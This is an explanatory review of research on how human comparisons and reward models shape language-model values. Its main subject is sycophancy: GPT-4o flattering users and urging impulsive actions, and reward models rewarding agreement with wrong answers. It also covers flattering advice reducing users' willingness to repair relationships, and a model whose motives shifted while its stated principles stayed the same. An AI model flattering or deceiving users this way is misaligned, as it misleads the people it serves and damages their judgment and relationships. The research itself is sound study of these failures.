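### What the newer data change

Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that the preference for agreement in human data is modest, and that much of it appears where the user is right. It also depends on the dataset. Collecting comparisons differently can nearly eliminate the preference and, on some questions, reverse it. These findings narrow the simple account that Sharma and colleagues' results encouraged, in which annotators prefer responses that agree with users and models learn to flatter.

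Optimization can amplify a modest preference. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreeableness, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the poem example. If the answers differed in nothing else and the model started out equally likely to give either one, a β of 5 would lead it to give the more agreeable answer about 85% of the time. For Community Alignment, the same calculation would raise 52% to 62%. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these figures are only illustrative.

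A reward model may also generalize too broadly. If most users in a dataset are right, good answers will usually agree with them, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. It would then favor answers that agree with users who are wrong, even if the judges never did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but could not measure it because they trained no models on the three datasets. They suggest that developers check the balance of valid and invalid claims before training and reweight the data where needed.

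### Judges that follow a rubric

When a model judges the answers, its instructions can introduce a preference for agreement that no human judge expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections, even of factual errors.

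For each of 20 values, the researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, one with a rubric that emphasized the value and the other with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. A judging model supplied the rewards. The researchers tested the copies on more than 3,000 messages written to invite sycophancy.

After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of their answers, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. A model trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.89% of its answers. The emphasizing rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, with the largest difference, 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The overall difference grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500.

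The direction of the effect is clear, but its size does not carry over to ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately searched for values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Even with the selected rubrics, inappropriate agreement was only about 2 points higher than with the neutral judge. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 existing models, with no further training.

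### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of this kind involved direct feedback from users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

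OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had ended up with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

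Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user signals. It later called this the wrong decision. The measures from the user trial included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same kind of approval it had used in training. A model that had become better at pleasing people would naturally do well on such a test.

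The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about what caused the change in the model's behavior. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the update's changes one by one, and said each may have contributed. Thumbs ratings also differ from preference comparisons because each one rates a single answer. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

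### Why people prefer flattering advice

Experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, help explain why the GPT-4o update did well with users. The researchers first compared how often 11 models and people endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

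They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

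| Effect of sycophantic advice | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, but they appeared after a single conversation. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. This may be because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

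Even so, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value seeing themselves as good and honorable, and that flattery lets them do so without changing anything. Earlier research found that people consider an algorithm fairer when its decision favors them. Similarly, participants in Cheng's study often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If annotators make the same mistake, telling them to choose the more honest answer may not help much, because the flattering answer can seem honest to the person it flatters.

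The experiments are only indirect evidence about preference comparisons. Each participant rated one kind of advice, so nobody compared a flattering reply with a candid one side by side, which might have made the difference easier to notice. The advice also only endorsed or disapproved, and people might like a tactful correction as much as flattery, as they often did in Sharma and colleagues' test with misconceptions. In the live chats, nobody independent had judged who was at fault, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been right. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the Reddit community had already ruled against the writer, and the effects there were larger.

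## Whose judgment comparisons record, and how considered it is

A comparison doesn't record the annotator's reasons, so it also can't show whether the annotator had any.

### What an annotator does

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want assistants to use stored personal information. Participants saw questions they had asked ChatGPT, each with two answers side by side. They used a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", to mark which answer they would rather receive, and could add a note explaining why.

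The Bradley–Terry loss does not use the note or the difference between "much" and "slightly". Participants chose the middle of the scale, "about the same", in 148 of the 821 judgments the researchers kept. A form without that option would have recorded a winner in those cases too.

Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. The sample is very small, and opinions about personalization may be less stable than moral ones.

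### Choices with no opinion behind them

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave what looked like random answers. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contain the same problem. In their view, developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

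- *Non-attitude.* The annotator has no preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- *Constructed preference.* The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. One person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. It may have seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.
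- *Measurement artifact.* The annotator misreads the answer or the task. One person gave 47 points on one occasion, and 1 point on another, to a reply that merely repeated the question.
- *Genuine preference.* The annotator has a real view, though it may not be settled yet.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which participants scored language models' answers. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

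These cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only inconsistent scores. They also give little support to the paper's claim that such failures are common in judgments about values. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved values, and the researchers classified three as constructed preferences and one as genuine. Their method made this pattern likely, because they identified non-attitudes partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content.

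The evidence on wording, which bears more directly on ethics, comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. A person's two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen real differences. One prompt asked how a security researcher would look for an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the reworded version asked for detailed steps and left out that condition.

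### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

The paper also reports that removing the least consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, which seems too high. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and compared them with panels drawn from everyone. Panels of more consistent annotators reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, and panels of less consistent annotators did so on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, although only the first result shows the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. PluriHarms also deliberately includes prompts that divide people, and a small change in the panel can easily change the verdict on those.

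The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissive verdicts. But they measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests about self-harm can look less consistent than someone who rates them all as very harmful.

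Random choices weaken a reward without reversing it. Suppose that 90% of judges with an opinion prefer an honest answer to a lie, but a third of all choices are random. The honest answer then wins about 77% of comparisons, and its advantage in reward falls from 2.20 to 1.19. A habit that most annotators share, such as choosing the longer answer, does not average out, so it adds a preference for length to the reward. A developer who optimizes harder to make up for the weakened preference for honesty also strengthens the preference for length.

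Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks at three levels of cost:

- For routine work, show annotators 5% to 8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.
- For important datasets, also test reworded versions of 10% to 15% of items.
- For datasets that many developers will use, repeat 20% to 30% of items after a week or two, and interview 10 to 20 annotators.

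Interviews can reveal that annotators understand a word differently, which repeating the same comparisons does not detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning with perfect consistency.

Developers could then drop unreliable responses or give them less weight, clarify the instructions, or ask about accuracy and tone separately. The researchers say it is still unclear whether filtering or weighting produces better reward models. In PluriHarms, dropping the less consistent annotators would also have removed many of the more permissive ones, changing whose judgment the data recorded.

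### Who the annotators are and how developers combine their votes

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the choice of annotators matters. In the study, 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. An average of three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, counting differences of as little as one point.

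The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and scored the models with GPT-4o-mini. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences do not show that one group judges better, because the groups may have different standards. Conservative and Black participants had already rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had.

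The way of combining ratings had a larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The methods they compared differed partly in how much data they provided. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers, while raters were unanimous on only about 15% of answers. The amount of data can't explain why averaging worked so much better than using one rater, since both leave one label per answer. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, because ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. The results therefore support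 using every rater's judgment more clearly than they support preserving disagreement. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that minority views survived training.

Majority voting on comparisons also exaggerates a preference before training begins. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer flattery. If three annotators vote on each comparison, the flattering answer wins about 65% of the time, and with 101 annotators it wins about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to the results would treat a mild preference as a strong one. Preference optimization can then amplify it further.

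### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions implied by seven public reward models with those of real people. The questions included 493 multiple-choice items from Pew Research Center surveys, on subjects from science to personal relationships. Each reward model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If three options had rewards of 1, 0 and −1, for example, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then measured how closely each model's shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

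The match between models and people in general varied mostly from model to model. On questions from PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Part of this range may come from the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward keeps the options in the same order but makes the shares more extreme.

The ranking of groups was more stable across the seven models, with an average correlation between rankings of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

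The study did not compare the models with the people who labeled their training data, so it does not show that Southerners with little formal education did most of the annotation. Another possible explanation is that a reward model with only a weak preference between options gives them nearly equal shares, so it best matches groups whose answers are spread out. Rankings also don't show how large the differences between groups are.

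Elle then tried to make the models represent particular groups by adding a description of a person to the prompt or telling the model to answer as a member of the group. Neither approach reliably improved the match, and most models did better without the addition. This suggests that developers cannot correct for a narrow group of annotators just by telling the finished reward model whom to represent. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer reward models may respond better.

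The models also differed in how they treated stereotypes. In one test, a Christian and a Muslim flee a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Without further evidence, the right answer is "unknown". Some models tended to reward the stereotyped answer in such cases, others rewarded "unknown" even when the text gave the answer, and one never preferred "unknown".

### SEAL: which features earn a reward

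In *SEAL* (2024), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues made an early attempt to measure what a reward model learns from comparisons. They studied a small, public 435-million-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every text for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were *target features*, which the developers wanted to reward. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were *spoiler features*, which a model might learn to reward by accident.

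The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same, an amount they call the *feature imprint*. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81 (rewards ranged from about −8 to 7). The comparisons had therefore taught the model something close to what Anthropic intended, though it still rewarded eloquence.

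After training, the reward model scored the human-chosen answer higher in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. The researchers call the remaining 26% *alignment resistance*. In the abstract, this figure seems to cover only pairs where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human choice, but in the results section it is a share of all pairs. Resistance was concentrated in pairs where GPT-4 Turbo and the human choice differed. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs it ranked wrongly both times.

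"Resistance" is a misleading name if many of the choices were nearly arbitrary. If annotators picked the answer they generally prefer 85% of the time, they would repeat about three quarters of their choices, and even a perfect model of their preferences would mispredict 15% of the recorded ones. HH-RLHF may well contain many nearly arbitrary choices. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs, and Sharma and colleagues' statistical model and a much larger preference model each predicted only about 71% of the dataset's choices.

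Tone had a small effect of its own. When Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by about 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

### When a value and a style always appear together

A reward model can correctly predict every choice in its training data and still have learned the wrong reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives that fit the data equally well.

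Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is honest and formal while the other is dishonest and informal. Let $a$ be the reward for honesty and $b$ the reward for formality. The difference in reward is always $a+b$. If annotators choose the honest, formal answer 90% of the time, the data show that $a+b = 2.20$, but not how much each part contributes. Now the model has to compare an honest, informal answer with a dishonest, formal one. The difference is $a-b$, which could be almost anything:

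| Reward for honesty | Reward for formality | Predicted preference for the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 10% |

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test nine language models. A prompt listed up to 40 choices that a user had made between two AI tools. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. Other surface features included whether a tool adapts to its user.

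The models followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 predictions, and every model scored below the 50% expected by chance. Showing the models more choices made no difference, understandably, since every added choice contained the same ambiguity. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%.

A prediction based on style was not strictly a mistake, since the user's choices fit both explanations, but the result shows which explanation the models favored. It is more worrying that they followed the value only 33% of the time when the researchers explicitly told them to. The models did well when the researchers also told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble recognizing the value behind a series of choices. The researchers checked that people could match each option to its value and style, but people did not take the same test, so there is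 no human score for comparison.

The models learned only from examples in the prompt, so the benchmark does not show what a reward model would learn from thousands of comparisons, or what a language model would learn from fine-tuning. All nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also several generations old. Real data rarely tie a value to a style as perfectly as the benchmark does.

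Demonstrations can be just as ambiguous. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* showed this in a fictional setting where a model assigns ships to trade routes. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then learned to imitate 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit meant choosing the same ship. Because these demonstrations fit both motives, the earlier training determined which one each copy favored when the two later conflicted. The first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

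Replacing 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with decisions that clearly favored the opposite motive changed this. The first copy then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the first copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Developers can do the same with comparisons by removing the ambiguity from some pairs. For the question about a partner's messages, they could show annotators two equally gentle answers of the same length, one that excuses the snooping and one that doesn't.

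## How values from imitated text persist in reward models

When comparisons leave a choice open, a reward model can fall back on what it learned earlier by imitation, because developers do not build reward models from scratch. They take an existing language model, usually one that has already gone through fine-tuning, and replace its last layer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the change. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its *hidden representation*, and the last layer turns that list into a score for each possible next token. In a reward model, a new layer turns the list into a single reward:

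$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and the answer, and $u$ is a list of weights. Training on comparisons adjusts both, but the model first learned $h$ by imitating text. According to *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, most of the features a reward model uses already existed in the pretrained model.

The two kinds of evidence are therefore not independent. Preference optimization multiplies an answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$. Imitation largely determines that starting probability and also influences the reward, r. Suppose judges split evenly between two answers, but the language model and the reward model both give the first odds of 1.5 to 1. The trained model would then give the first answer 69% of the time at β = 1 and 92% of the time at β = 5. Enough comparisons of those two answers would correct the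 reward, so the risk of this bias is greatest for choices that the comparisons rarely cover.

### Scoring every possible word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such leanings by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Scoring every token, rather than a sample, guarantees finding the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

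The researchers applied it to ten public reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. Two came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest reward to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama to "freedom".

The statistical evidence in this first study was ambiguous about why the reward models differed. The underlying model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly the reward models ranked tokens. When the researchers also included each model's leaderboard position, position had a coefficient of 0.69 and the underlying model only 0.05. But the three highest-placed models in the sample were all built on the largest Gemma 2, so the analysis could not cleanly separate the two factors.

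Many of the reward models also favored common words. With a word's positive or negative tone held constant, more frequent words scored higher as "the greatest thing ever" in five of the ten models and as "the worst thing ever" in eight. This looks like a remnant of imitation, although annotators may also like plain words.

### Agency, communion and the moral foundations

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, then tested the difference between "freedom" and "love" more systematically. They used the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated:

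- *The Big Two* contains words about *agency*, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship").
- *The Moral Foundations Dictionary* contains words about five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

They also wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, by varying the adjective, the word "ever" and the request for a one-word answer. Scoring the whole vocabulary 54 times would have taken too much computation, so for these prompts they scored only words from the two dictionaries, 263 from the Big Two and 2,040 from the other.

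On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Llama-based models give agency words high scores whatever the question.

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the values in each group followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five about communion and none about agency, while Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words, so they favored agency only relative to the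 Gemma-based models.

The results for the moral foundations are harder to interpret. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On questions about the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of question, which is better evidence of a general tendency to reward those words than of a high regard for authority.

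### Tracing the difference to the underlying models

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they were built from should show the same pattern. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the Big Two list. They found the pattern in both the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models, and the pretrained versions. The pretrained result matters more because Google and Meta had already trained the instruction-tuned versions on their own demonstrations and comparisons.

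They also compared the models in a way that did not depend on a word list. They applied the formula that DPO uses for the reward to two separate models. It gives the reward that would turn one model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. This log-ratio is an *implicit reward*. In DPO, $\pi_2$ is a trained version of $\pi_1$, but nobody trained Llama from Gemma, so here the formula only describes the reward that would have been needed.

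Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 50%, while Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 15%. At β = 1, and leaving out the constant, the implicit reward from Gemma to Llama is 2.30 for "Freedom" and −1.39 for "Love". But a meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million would get 6.91, although both models would almost never produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The results are 0.63 for "Freedom", −0.52 for "Love" and almost zero for the meaningless token.

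To check this weighted score, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original in the prompt format from that training, those words ranked as the top ten.

They then compared the actual models. Of the 85,517 tokens that the vocabularies of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a pair of asterisks used for bold type. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size.

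Other research supports treating a difference between two models as evidence of their training. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on ordinary web text. When a model had been fine-tuned on false claims about baking, words such as "cake" and "culinary" stood out, even though the web text was unrelated to baking. However, they compared each fine-tuned model only with its own original, whereas Gemma and Llama differ in their data, design and later training, and the log-ratio combines all of these differences.

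An implicit reward can also reflect wording more than values. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend more on the specific tokens in an answer than ordinary reward models' rewards do. Raising the implicit reward of one answer can lower that of another with the same meaning. For example, a habit of using asterisks for bold type produced one of the largest differences between the two models. The word lists are better evidence of a difference in values because they average over many words.

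### Retraining with identical comparisons

The ten public reward models differed in more than their underlying models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, used the same comparisons and settings for both, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. One dataset contained about 77,000 comparisons, and they took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from a second, much larger dataset.

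With the first dataset, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. Each model moved toward the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

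Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Many projects can obtain that much data, and HH-RLHF alone is larger. But more data may not always be enough. Reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a large gap. That team used a method that preserves the underlying model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

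The researchers also built a reward model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. It favored communion even more than the Gemma-based model did. The gap between it and the other models did not narrow during training on the first dataset, and it remained after training on the largest sample of the second.

The comparisons and settings were identical in these experiments, so the starting model caused the difference. But all the starting models were instruction-tuned, so the difference could have come from pretraining, instruction tuning or both. The evidence for pretraining is that the pretrained Gemma and Llama show the same pattern. A stricter test would change only the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* did this for language models, though not for reward models. After identical post-training, a model pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI acted badly in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for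 a model without that text.

### How much the one-word test can show

A one-word answer leaves out most of what matters in moral advice. Two equally candid replies about reading a partner's messages might differ in emphasis, one on the partner's right to privacy and the other on repairing the relationship. Nobody has tested whether a Llama-based reward model would favor the first and a Gemma-based one the second, though that would be a natural guess. The 2025 study did find similar patterns in answers several tokens long, which is some reassurance that they aren't limited to single words.

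A later study, Elle's *The Dialect Tax* (2026), gives reason for caution. It used the same one-word method to compare standard American English with other dialects, including African American Vernacular English. Words found only in the other dialects received higher rewards than words found only in standard English. But when Elle gave reward models whole reasoning problems with their correct answers, rewards were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and higher for African American English on logic and planning. This second test has its own weakness. The two versions of a problem are different prompts, and training on comparisons only determines the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

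The highest-scoring tokens can also be strange. After training, the Qwen-based model's top answer was a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word from the legal disclaimers in software licenses. The Llama-based model's top five included "LOVE" but not "freedom". The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" summarizes a difference in averages and does not hold for every model.

The retrained models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, leaving the original ones fixed. Training all the parameters might have changed the models more. The public reward models had up to 27 billion parameters and showed the same difference, so small size alone does not explain it. It is still unknown how many comparisons a large model would need to lose the difference.

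Neither a preference for freedom over love nor the opposite is a moral failing. The results show that a leaning can persist, but a harmful one might be easier to remove, because judges would reject it more consistently. For comparison, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for sycophancy in *One Bias After Another*. They selected questions that each model could judge correctly, had the user suggest a wrong answer, and measured how often the model rewarded agreement with it.

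| Developer of the reward model | Underlying model | Rewarded agreement with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 24% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

Skywork trained its three models in the same way, and its two larger ones, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, differed by 7 percentage points. The two models built on Llama, which came from different developers, differed by 27 points. For this failing, the later training seems to have mattered more than the family of the underlying model, though there were only four models and each faced a somewhat different set of questions.

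Comparisons may also introduce failings of their own. In the 2025 study, reward models built on Gemma and those built on Llama both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspected that these words had appeared mostly in rejected answers, and that a reward model trained to avoid hateful text had therefore learned to mark down the groups that such text targets. They did not test this explanation.

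### Honesty and kindness during preference optimization

A second line of evidence comes from language models during preference optimization. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how models balance honesty against kindness. In one scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model is told the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses what the speaker would say from eight options: four descriptions and their negations.

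To interpret the choices, the researchers used a mathematical model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. It gives each possible remark $u$ a total value:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The first term is high if the listener can infer the true rating from the remark, and the second is high if the remark makes the listener feel good. The third is high if the remark gives the listener the intended impression of how the speaker balances honesty and kindness. A separate number, φ, represents this impression on a scale from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The speaker is more likely to choose remarks with a higher total value. People who try to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to make remarks such as "not amazing", which conveys some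 of the truth and spares the baker's feelings.

Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights (ω) and φ at checkpoints throughout eight training runs. The runs covered every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned), two comparison datasets (HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, whose judgments come from a model) and two methods (DPO and PPO).

The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. But with either dataset and either method, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and the two did not converge. The gap between the retrained reward models also narrowed early and then persisted. The result here is more notable because each run began with fine-tuning on the preferred answers from its dataset, which should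 have made the starting models more alike.

Murthy and colleagues concluded that the starting model and its pretraining data "may have an outsized impact" compared with the dataset or the method. The study used only two starting models, both instruction-tuned, so it cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the developers' later training. It also covers only one narrow type of social situation.

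The PPO results do not fit the pattern. Under DPO, φ rose almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama, but under PPO it ended near 0.7 for both models, with either dataset. This may be because all the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten reward models in the studies of "freedom" and "love", so Qwen may have picked up some of Llama's leanings through the reward.

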